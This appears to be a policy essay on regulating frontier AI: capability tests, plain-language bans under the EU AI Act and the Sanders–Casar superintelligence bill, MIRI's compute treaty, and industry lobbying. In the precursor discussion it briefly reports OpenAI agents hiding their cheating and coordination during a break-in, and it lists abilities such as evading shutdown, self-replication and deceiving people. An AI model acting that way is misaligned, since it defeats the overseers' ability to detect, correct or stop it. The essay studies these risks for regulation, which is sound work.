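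A fixed protocol can go out of date quickly. Astra already has full marks on ExploitBench, so a much better model couldn't score any higher. Companies can also train for a known test. Braithwaite would expect a detailed protocol to need a series of amendments. The regulator could avoid some of them by fixing a principle for choosing the set-up. For example, the developer could be required to submit its strongest set-up, and if the regulator found a better one, the higher score would count. Each set-up would still need the same number of runs.

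OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, proposes a simpler measurement. Shared thresholds would be based mainly on perplexity, alongside other tests, and developers would show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that predicting the next fragment is, on average, as hard for the model as guessing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Nobody has to write clever prompts to measure it, which would remove much of the room for argument.

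According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies. One reason is that companies divide text into fragments of different lengths. If a model whose fragments average four characters has a perplexity of 8, an equally good model with five-character fragments has a perplexity of 8^(5/4), or about 13.5. A regulator could correct for this by supplying the text itself and measuring perplexity per character. Pachocki also pointed out that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, which would be harder to correct for. OpenAI's published perplexity figures also come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

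### Hidden tests

A regulator could instead write its own tests and keep them secret, so that developers can't train their models on the problems or lobby over their wording. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that auditors set their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company has picked, and that they protect their criteria from gaming.

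Test questions are hard to keep secret. If the model runs on the developer's computers, employees there could read the questions as they arrive. The regulator would therefore need either a copy of the model or a secure arrangement that stops the developer from keeping records. Otherwise, it would have to replace the questions after each use. This work requires biologists and security experts, whom governments are only beginning to hire for their testing bodies.

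Keeping a test secret also makes its mistakes harder to find. Outsiders could check SWE-bench Verified because its problems were public, and a secret test with as many faults might stay in use for years. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. A regulator could do this by showing a developer the questions its model had passed, once the result was final, so that the developer could challenge any faulty ones. The regulator would then retire all the questions it had shown, so that the developer couldn't use them to train for the next test.

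### Who has to prove what

The 24-hour example suggests that the burden of proof can matter more than the test. At present, the developer usually has nearly all the evidence, so it is better placed than the regulator to prove whether its model is below the threshold. Requiring the developer to prove this also removes the benefit of withholding results.

OpenAI has moved some way towards this idea. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally a "safety case", which is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because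 it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But the people who prepare the case and the people who judge it work for the same company, and a burden of proof protects the public only if someone outside the company can find that the developer hasn't met it.

The main objection is that nobody can prove that an ability is absent. OpenAI's own framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. If a regulator demanded certainty, no developer could provide it, and the threshold would become a ban on all advanced models. If the regulator accepted a few tests that didn't find the ability, the burden of proof would mean little. A workable law would need to state how much testing is enough, for example a given number of expert hours with full access and no safeguards. It could then fine a developer that had declared a model below the threshold if someone later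 found the ability in it, and pay that person a reward.

### Acting before the answer is known

OpenAI tightened its controls for Astra without waiting for proof that the model had the ability in question. A legislature could require developers to do the same by applying the duties to any model if the developer or a public evaluator cannot rule out that it has the ability.

This would change what a developer gains from testing. Suppose the safeguards cost 50 million dollars, thorough tests cost 5 million, and there is a 40 percent chance that the tests will show the model to be safely below the threshold. If the safeguards are compulsory until someone rules out the ability, testing costs the developer 5 million and saves it 20 million on average, so it will test. If the safeguards are compulsory only after someone proves the ability, the same tests save nothing and may oblige the developer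 to pay for the safeguards, so a developer that cared only about money would avoid them.

Developers of harmless models that nobody can clear quickly bear the cost of the tests, and small companies would find it hardest to pay. A lower trigger based on compute or a cheap automated test would spare most of them the full tests.

Legislators would also have to decide when a precautionary classification ends. If it lapses after six months, a developer can wait for it to expire. If it lasts until a public evaluator accepts the developer's tests, the developer has a reason to produce good tests, but also a strong reason to press the evaluator to accept them quickly.

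## Plain-language bans: prohibited uses and superintelligence

A capability threshold depends on a test, which a company can dispute. A plain-language ban names what nobody may do, without setting a number. The European Union has banned several uses of AI this way since February 2025, and some American legislators now want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The European bans mostly cover things that companies and officials do to people, such as reading workers' emotions from their faces. Outsiders would have much more trouble seeing whether a model violates a superintelligence ban, because that depends on what the model is able to do.

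### The prohibited practices in the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act originally prohibited eight practices. They include exploiting people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in harmful ways, scoring citizens on their social conduct, and building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet. A company that breaks one of these bans risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

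The eight prohibitions fit on about two pages. Two days after they took effect, the European Commission published about 140 pages of guidelines explaining them. That length alone doesn't show that anyone weakened the bans, though the growth resembles the Volcker Rule's. Many of the pages contain examples, and some of them narrow an exception. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what Article 5 means.

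The biggest limits on the bans are in Article 5 itself. It prohibits predicting whether someone will commit a crime if the prediction is based "solely" on profiling or personality traits, so police who add a relevant fact about the person's conduct may escape the ban. The ban on manipulative techniques applies only if they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Police may use live face recognition in public to look for missing people, terrorists and suspects in listed serious crimes. European governments pressed for much of that last exception, which shows that governments as well as companies seek exceptions to bans.

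Legislators have since added to the list. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, in force since July 2026, bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. Legislators did not have to settle how to measure a model's abilities first, because the bans cover a recognisable kind of product.

### One ban applied to a call centre

The Act takes about 60 words to ban AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble gives two grounds for the ban: the weak scientific basis of such systems and the imbalance of power between employer and worker.

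Suppose a call centre buys software that listens to its 500 employees and tells managers which of them sound angry. This is plainly illegal, and the Commission's guidelines give a very similar example. The company's lawyers might suggest four changes.

A company could use the software on its customers instead. The Commission allows a shop or call centre to track customers' emotions if it meets the Act's other requirements, because the ban protects workers and students. But a telephone call includes the worker's voice as well as the customer's, so an inspector would have to check whether the software ignores the worker.

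They could also convert the calls to text and analyse only the words. The Commission reads the ban as covering only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a voice, a face or a way of typing, so analysing the tone of a written text is outside it. Article 5 doesn't mention biometric data in this ban, but the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system does. The Commission's reading may leave the largest gap, because the managers would learn much the same thing about their staff.

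Another option is to report tiredness instead of anger. The preamble treats pain and fatigue as physical states, so that airlines and haulage firms can detect when a pilot or driver is falling asleep. A call centre has less need to know this, so an inspector might reasonably ask what else the "fatigue score" measures.

Finally, the company could claim a medical or safety reason, such as preventing burnout. This would probably fail because the Commission reads the exception narrowly. Under its reading, the exception does not cover general monitoring of stress at work, and "safety" means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud.

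The ban still works reasonably well despite these changes. It stops the original product, and the agency's reading closes one of the four ways round it. The remaining disputes are about what the software does, and a worker, a trade union or a rival vendor can raise them with little more than a sales brochure as evidence. However, we can't tell from this example how inspectors behave in practice, and reading an exception narrowly has little effect if nobody inspects the call centre.

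### The superintelligence statement and the Sanders–Casar bill

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Signatories included the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a 2026 bill from Sanders's Senate office against new data centres, quotes the statement's central demand, which is under 30 words long. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

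Few detailed proposals would attract both Hinton and Bannon. The statement did, partly because it left the difficult choices to others. It doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus, or whether scientists employed by AI companies count. These omissions are harmless in a petition, but in a statute the answers would determine when the ban ends.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas turned the demand into a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a permanent ban on building or deploying superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI, defined as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence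 was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

The pause would bar companies from resuming work until the department had enough staff, so they would want Congress to fund it quickly, even though an industry normally gains when its regulator is short of staff. They would also want to supply the staff themselves, and might press for "clear rules" that were short and lenient.

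Under the bill, individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution. The penalties would also apply to attempts to circumvent the ban or the pause.

### Different accounts of the same definition

Descriptions of the banned systems vary. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains. A press release from Sanders's Senate office the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, uses "surpass" instead. By 23 September, the sponsors were describing systems that exceed human performance across "most domains", in a press release published as Orlando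 Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists particular abilities and doesn't compare the systems with people.

| Account | Comparison with people | Other grounds for the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors' summary, 3 September | Matches or exceeds them across a broad range of domains or tasks | Able to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government |
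| Sponsors' press release, 3 September | Surpasses human intelligence | Able to overthrow governments, or has abilities such as subverting shutdown commands |
| Sponsors' press release, 23 September | Exceeds them across most domains | Able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |
| Stan, 25 September | Beats them in most domains or tasks | Able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment |
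| Crowell & Moring, 18 November | None | Able to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission, or keep running when someone tries to shut it down, among other criteria |

Stan's account links to the bill and is probably the best guide to its main definition. Crowell & Moring's list may come from another part of the bill. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar also pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify their own functions.

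None of these accounts connects a company with the change from "match" to "exceed", and the sponsors used both ideas on the same day, before they had released the full text, so it would be a mistake to read the change as a victory for industry. They may have changed it because the first wording covered products already on sale. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hoped the technology would produce medical breakthroughs.

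### Applying the definitions to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day the sponsors published their first summary. Astra would probably have been illegal under that summary's definition. The model writes software, translates, answers questions in law and chemistry, and had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser. It would be hard to deny that these tasks cover a "broad range", or that the model at least matches an ordinary person across them.

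OpenAI could defend itself by citing weak results, such as Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games at a low reasoning setting. But the summary also covers a system that "can easily be modified" to reach human performance, and choosing the highest setting, which is easy for a customer to do, more than tripled that score. The wording about modification would be worth keeping in any version of the ban, because it stops a company from selling a dangerous model with its abilities turned down.

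The later definition, under which a system "exceeds" people across "most domains", is far more open to dispute. Suppose an agency lists 20 domains, and a model beats the average adult in 16 of them but leading specialists in only 4. The ban applies only if the agency compares the model with average adults. That choice matters much more than the difference between "match" and "exceed", yet none of the published descriptions specifies the comparison group.

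The list of domains can also change the result, even if the model and the wording of the ban stay the same. Suppose programming is one of the 4 domains where the model beats specialists, and the agency divides it into 20 separate fields in which the model also wins. The model now beats specialists in 23 of 39 domains, or 59 percent, which counts as "most".

The second ground, being able to disempower humanity, is even harder to apply because nobody can safely test for it. A prosecutor would have to argue from much smaller tests, such as Astra's attacks on software, and OpenAI would reply that being able to attack a browser doesn't show that a model could overpower a government. The first summary made the prosecutor's work easier by including systems that could "undermine" the US government, which a model able to break into federal networks might do. The later press release omits that word.

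Astra would probably have most trouble with the list of precursors. Any good programming assistant speeds up AI research to some extent. OpenAI's agents also tried to hide their cheating and coordination during the Hugging Face break-in (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). If a single instance of deception or intrusion is enough to trigger it, the ban on precursors would cover many existing models long before anyone proved that one was superintelligent.

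### Hernandez's case for banning precursors

Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer with experience at multinational technology companies, argued in 2025 that a workable ban has to name such precursors. She was writing about proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most of what a person can. Campaigners often defined the banned systems as whatever might lead to human extinction. Hernandez objected that if a court can recognise a banned system only by that result, nobody will be left to enforce the ban by the time it applies.

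Her objection is slightly too strong as a criticism of the Sanders–Casar bill, which bans systems able to cause the disaster and so could apply before it happens. But proving that a system has that ability requires a forecast, which a company will contest for as long as it can, so the objection still holds in practice.

She compared what an AI company would do in the meantime to corporate tax avoidance. Multinationals commonly arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as the law permits, with audited accounts to prove that each step is legal. By her rough estimate, they achieve about 80 percent of what the legislature wanted to prevent. An AI developer's lawyers would similarly find the unclear parts of a ban and advise the company to build right up to them. Society can survive lost tax revenue, but Hernandez doubted that it could survive companies avoiding a superintelligence ban to the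 same extent.

Fines would make this worse, since companies can budget for them. A company with a turnover of 10 billion euros faces a maximum fine of 700 million under Article 5. If it thinks officials have a one-in-twenty chance of catching it, the expected fine is 35 million, which may be less than the profit from the banned product. Hernandez expected an AGI ban to take the form of product safety law with fines like these. The American bill doesn't fit that prediction because it threatens chief executives with 20 years in prison, which they can't treat as a business expense.

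Her remedy was to ban specific abilities that come before the disaster. As illustrations, she offered a model's ability to copy itself without human help, acquire resources on a large scale, or systematically deceive people. A company would be liable once its model had a banned ability, regardless of the company's intent or whether anyone had been harmed. European data protection law already works somewhat like this, since a company can be fined for poor security before anyone steals its data.

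She compared this with nuclear arms control, where officials use figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The comparison supports her less than it seems to. International inspectors use those figures as a guide for detecting the loss of enough material for a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty itself forbids most countries from making "nuclear weapons" and doesn't define the term. So the nuclear system resembles the chemical weapons treaty, with a ban in plain words and numbers that inspectors use to guide their work.

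A precise list of features can also fail badly if they are the wrong features. From 1994 to 2004, American federal law banned certain semi-automatic rifles by name, and others if they accepted a detachable magazine and had at least two features from a list that included a pistol grip, a bayonet mount and a flash suppressor. Manufacturers removed the bayonet mount and the flash suppressor and went on selling otherwise similar rifles. A ban on AI "self-replication" would fail in the same way if a developer could satisfy it by requiring an employee to click a button before each copy.

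Precursors work best when a company can't remove the listed feature without removing the danger. The ability to break into well-protected computers comes close, because the ability itself is the danger. "Deceiving people" is a much weaker precursor, because a model that bluffs in a card game deceives people, and the law would need to say why that doesn't count.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit that thinks superintelligence is likely to kill everyone. Its draft international agreement of November 2025 almost entirely avoids defining the term. It would ban training a model with more than 10^24 operations and have inspectors monitor training above 10^22. Governments would also have to register any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s.

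A company can also go right up to this limit, but the limit is meant to be far below the point of danger. GPT-4 used about 20 times the permitted amount of computation in 2023. An unregistered group of 16 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about five years to reach the limit. To leave a margin of safety, the draft would ban a great many systems that are not superintelligent, and officials would never have to decide whether a system was.

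Better training methods would gradually use up that margin. At the rate Epoch AI estimated for earlier language models, it would shrink tenfold in about 27 months. MIRI therefore also proposes to restrict research that would make training more efficient or otherwise bring superintelligence closer. Officials would then have to judge whether a mathematician's paper on faster algorithms was dangerous AI research, so counting operations postpones the problem of defining what is banned and shifts some of it from companies to scientists.

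The clear drawback of a 10^24 limit is that it would prevent developers from training successors to most of the leading models people now use. The Sanders–Casar pause has a limit ten times higher and is supposed to be temporary. Both limits depend on agreement about how to count, but a 5 percent dispute over the total matters little when a company wants to use many times the legal limit.

### Vague laws that courts enforce

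Defenders of a plain ban reply that legislatures often pass laws with imprecise terms. Courts convict people of murder, fraud and negligence even though it is not always clear what each term covers.

American competition law is a more exact parallel, because it restrains rich companies with a short ban backed by prison sentences. The Sherman Act of 1890 makes every agreement "in restraint of trade" illegal, and individuals can now receive up to ten years in prison. Congress did not define the phrase. Read literally, it covers almost any contract, since a bakery that promises its bread to one café cannot sell the same loaves to another. In 1911 the Supreme Court decided that Congress had meant only unreasonable restraints, which left defendants plenty of room to argue that theirs were reasonable. But the courts also made part of the ban clear by identifying conduct that no company could justify,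 and in 1940 the Supreme Court confirmed that fixing prices is illegal regardless of the reasons.

This is good evidence that an open-ended ban can work against powerful companies, and that Hernandez may be asking legislators for too much precision. It also took 50 years and a long series of cases. A superintelligence ban would apply to a handful of developers, and its supporters believe a single breach could be fatal. The Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to provide the bright lines much sooner, by publishing examples of models and practices it considered illegal.

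In another reply to Hernandez, a lawyer working in Tokyo said that Japan's tax authority deliberately leaves some boundaries unclear and punishes companies that exploit the wording in bad faith, but also publishes answers to companies' questions. If he is right, companies stay further from an unclear line than from a clear one. Braithwaite makes the same argument for principles, and both arguments require an authority that is skilled, honest and willing to offend large companies.

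Criminal penalties limit how vague an American law can be. Courts may refuse to enforce a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids, and they tend to resolve serious doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favour. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had been applying the clause to an imagined, typical version of each crime. The Court added that it did not doubt the validity of laws that apply similar wording to a person's actual conduct.

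That distinction would matter for superintelligence. A judge can use real results to decide whether a model exceeded specialists on given tasks, even if people argue over the tasks. To decide whether the model could disempower humanity, the judge would have to imagine a chain of events that nobody has observed. A definition based on disempowerment is easier for the public to understand and probably harder to defend in court. The 20-year sentence makes the ban difficult to treat as a cost of business, but it would also encourage judges to read the ban narrowly.

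### Objections to the scope of the ban

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, objects that the ban would cover useful systems. Its funding is a reason to check the objection, but the September summaries largely support it. A model that equals a good doctor, lawyer and engineer falls under "match or exceed", and many people would want to use it. The change to "exceeds" in "most domains" reduces the problem for current models but not for later ones, because a system that could find cures for many diseases would very likely exceed people in most fields of science.

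Supporters of the ban might accept that loss, much as American regulators accepted that an age limit would ground some healthy pilots. The disagreement is about how likely disaster is, which better drafting can't settle. Drafting can reduce the loss, for example by exempting systems that work only on a narrow problem such as predicting the shapes of proteins, but every exemption gives developers of general models a category they can claim their systems fit.

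Some people who share the sponsors' fears are also hesitant about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns for safeguards, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach" was necessary. However, the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. The industry doesn't have a single view, so a regulator could seek technical advice from people in it who want the ban to work.

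The bill had little chance in the Congress that received it, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again in 2027. According to Crowell & Moring, one of its co-sponsors, Representative Ro Khanna, also intends to propose a ban in the new Congress on models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems, until federal safeguards are in place. Banning this precursor would be narrower than banning superintelligence, but legislators would still have to decide how much of the design work a model may do.

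### Public understanding and visible breaches

Plain wording should let voters notice when someone weakens a ban. An amendment that changed "most domains" to "all domains" would look suspicious to anyone who read it, whereas a change to how officials count operations might interest only specialists. But readers often receive the wording second-hand. The Associated Press, which saw the bill before other outlets, described superintelligence as a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", without saying in how many domains. A careful voter who read that description and the law firm's list of abilities would have several different ideas of what Congress was considering.

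Politicians can also blur the meaning of a popular term. Common Dreams reports that in September 2026 President Trump ordered his administration to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. A statutory definition would protect the legal meaning, since a court would follow it, but in public debate "ban superintelligence" might still begin to sound like a demand to ban chatbots.

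Vivid descriptions have a related weakness. A British lawmaker who supports a similar ban called superintelligence "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Listeners understand at once why they should worry, but an official could not use the phrase to decide which of two models was legal.

How easily people can spot a breach depends more on what the law bans than on how plainly it is written. A call-centre worker can learn that her employer is analysing her voice, but people outside an AI company cannot tell that an unreleased model has begun to outperform specialists unless an employee speaks up or the company publishes the results. A superintelligence ban would therefore rely on inspectors almost from the start.

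Legislators could make breaches easier to see by plainly banning specific conduct around the model. For example, they could prohibit a developer from training any model above a low compute threshold without first registering it, or from deploying it, even internally, before a public evaluator has examined it. An employee would know if the developer had done either, and could report it without having to prove that the model was superintelligent. The general ban would still apply to a developer that followed both rules but built a forbidden system anyway. The agency would have to publish which comparison with people it uses to judge whether a model is superintelligent, which domains it counts and why, before a company with a finished model had billions of dollars depending on the answer.

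## Interviews and documents on industry influence over AI rules

Companies usually argue with officials in private over phrases such as "most domains", and no experiment can reveal what they say. Researchers instead interview people close to the process, or collect drafts, lobbying papers, news reports and spending records. This evidence can show what companies asked for and how a text changed, but it seldom shows that the request caused the change.

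### What the experts told Wei and colleagues

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They showed each expert a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

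| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for university research |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about training data |
| Status | 7 | Presenting the industry's engineers as the only real experts |
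| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and remedies officials consider. Some of the experts worried, for example, that the voluntary safety policies companies publish become the starting point for legislation. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight over technical details because they know the figures better than anyone else and can produce more of them. Disputes over capability thresholds are often about such details.

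Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. Most also thought that American AI policy was not captured at the time. They named 14 goals for regulation, so they would probably have disagreed about what a captured policy looks like.

The sample wasn't random, and the gap between the top two channels is only two interviews. The counts also show which channels interviewees thought of when prompted, and these may not be the ones that work best. Hardly any interviewees could describe how companies influence enforcement, because there were no rules for general-purpose AI to enforce yet.

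### What Birhane and colleagues found in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for capture in press reports. They defined 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies", and used them to label 100 articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum. The other 75 came from Reuters and were published around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final talks on the EU AI Act.

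They counted 249 instances. The most common types were attempts to influence public debate and evasion of existing law. Of the articles, 17 percent described companies disregarding a law and 14 percent described companies misinterpreting one. The most frequent justification, found in 16 percent of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

The choice of articles made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters ones. Advocacy was among the channels the experts mentioned most to Wei and colleagues, so it is probably rare in the Reuters articles because private dinners, unlike lawsuits, don't make the news.

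The definitions were also hard to apply. Two people labelled each article independently, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one in common for 44, and none in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion and dropped labels they couldn't agree on. The 27 definitions do poorly on Diver's measure of transparency, which is whether different readers give the same answer.

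Some of the mechanisms are not capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. A company that breaks copyright law may be relying on weak enforcement, but it hasn't changed a rule. An official who sincerely worries about competitiveness could be counted as "adopting industry framing". Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture there is or whether any mechanism affected a regulation. These counts therefore don't sufficiently support their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency.

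### Access to the drafting of the EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models only broad duties and leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, as CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* explains. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts, who began writing it in September 2024, and nearly 1,000 participants could comment. Signing and following the Code gives a company a straightforward way to show that it obeys the Act, while a company that refuses must show that its own methods work equally well.

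The drafters collected comments through a survey, working groups and separate workshops for model providers, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Euronews (2025) reports that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, concluded from interviews and lobby papers that technology companies had "structural advantages" in this process. Separate workshops are defensible because the providers must carry out the measures.

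Private access to the text is much harder to defend. Shortly before the drafting ended, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that a few leading American companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. This is an opinion article, but Nemitz had recently retired from a senior Commission post. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025) also reports that experts in the working groups complained of a lack of transparency from around the third draft.

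The campaign groups also objected to the consultancies that the Commission hired to help with the drafting. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports that the groups were about to complain to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest.

Some of what companies wanted is on record. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft of the Code "regulatory overreach". *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". The US government also wrote to the Commission to object to the Code.

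### What changed between the drafts

Torchio and Goodgeri compared the four versions.

| Version | Risks to society | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Lists six systemic risks | Sets out copyright duties |
| December 2024 | Moves some, such as risks to fundamental rights, to a second tier "for consideration" | |
| March 2025 | Weakens the second tier to risks "for potential consideration" | Makes large concessions to developers on copyright |
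| July 2025 | Removes the tiers | Drops whistleblower protection and adequacy assessments, keeps external evaluation |

Successive drafts weakened the Code in some ways and strengthened it in others. The final version removed the tiers, which human rights groups had criticized. It also requires outside evaluation of new models with systemic risk, though a developer can avoid this if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. But developers have to hand over full reports only when they release a model, so officials may learn of a danger too late to prevent it.

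After publication, the Commission's AI Office announced a one-year grace period for signatories that release new models and promised to treat them more leniently on fines. These concessions concern enforcement and do not appear in any of the four drafts.

The Code was voluntary, so companies could press for changes by threatening not to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that this threat was stronger because some officials had come to judge the Code by how many large companies signed it. Meta announced in February 2025, five months before the text was final, that it wouldn't sign. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* notes that the AI Act lets the Commission give a code general validity throughout the EU, and the Commission could have used this power to weaken the threat. Legislators who use a voluntary code could go further by stating in advance which rules will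 apply if companies refuse to sign.

### Who decides what is "appropriate"

The third draft's safety section used the word "appropriate" 107 times, according to Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”*. For example, it told developers to assess risks at "appropriate milestones" during training. Suggested milestones included every two- to fourfold increase in effective compute and the point before a model gains internet access. The draft also suggested that 20 business days could be enough for most evaluations.

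Inference Magazine argues that this wording gives the AI Office too much power. A junior official might order repeated, very long tests before letting training continue, and a developer couldn't predict this from the text. The magazine compares the danger to that of radiation rules, which it blames for making British nuclear power stations slow to build.

The same wording could equally help the companies. When the Code leaves a milestone open, the developer proposes one and defends it to the AI Office, and very few of the thousand people who could comment on the draft will see that discussion. The magazine's fear is more realistic if the AI Office is strong and suspicious. The fear that the wording will help companies is more realistic if the office is understaffed, as Torchio and Goodgeri considered it in 2025. The AI Office could reduce both dangers by publishing the milestones it has accepted,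 with its reasons, so that outsiders could object and developers would know what to expect.

### Late technical standards

For high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, the AI Act relies on technical standards as evidence of compliance. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, to write them.

Companies can afford to send staff to the committees for years, which charities usually can't. *Bias baked in*, a 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory that Birhane and colleagues cite, found that more than half of the members of the responsible committee worked for companies or consultancies. This is a weaker sign of capture than it looks, because most people who know how to build and test AI systems work in industry. But the public still depends on the remaining members to notice when a test is too easy.

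The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, and the committees missed that date. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues suspected some companies of deliberately slowing the work. Innocent explanations are at least as likely, since the subject was new and the committees work by consensus. Torchio and Goodgeri put the expected time at up to three years.

Companies benefited when the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that the EU adopted in 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl attribute the proposal for the law largely to lobbying by technology companies, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU*.

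When a law doesn't take effect until a standard is ready, a company that dislikes the law can delay it by prolonging arguments in the standards committee, even if it wins none of them. The AI Act does let the Commission adopt its own specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver. That power would discourage delay if companies expected the Commission to use it.

### How New York's RAISE Act lost its ban

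The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators had agreed to amend it the following year. The amendments narrowed which companies and models the law covered and removed the bill's central prohibition, which barred a large developer from releasing a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. They also cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, which left $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for any later one.

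In negotiations, legislators and the governor dropped the prohibition, which was close to a plain-language ban. They kept much more of the reporting duties. A developer must report a serious incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. This is only one case, but it suggests that legislators who want a ban should expect companies to concentrate their opposition on it.

The industry did apply pressure. In November 2025 the campaign fund Leading the Future named the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target in the congressional elections. The fund was backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But Hochul had another reason to copy California's law, since companies would then face similar duties in both states. President Trump's order against burdensome state laws, issued days before she signed, also gave her reason to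 be cautious.

### Lobbying and campaign money

In 2025 Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than 35 million euros on influencing EU technology rules, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. That total covers all technology rules and does not separate out spending on AI.

Wei and colleagues cite counts showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent in 2023, and that industry had hired 85 percent of them. They also cite a count for Europe, where 77 percent of the meetings on AI that senior Commission members registered that year were with industry. These figures are now old, but they show how unequal access was while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) reports that large member states supported the companies' effort to limit the rules for the models behind products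 such as ChatGPT.

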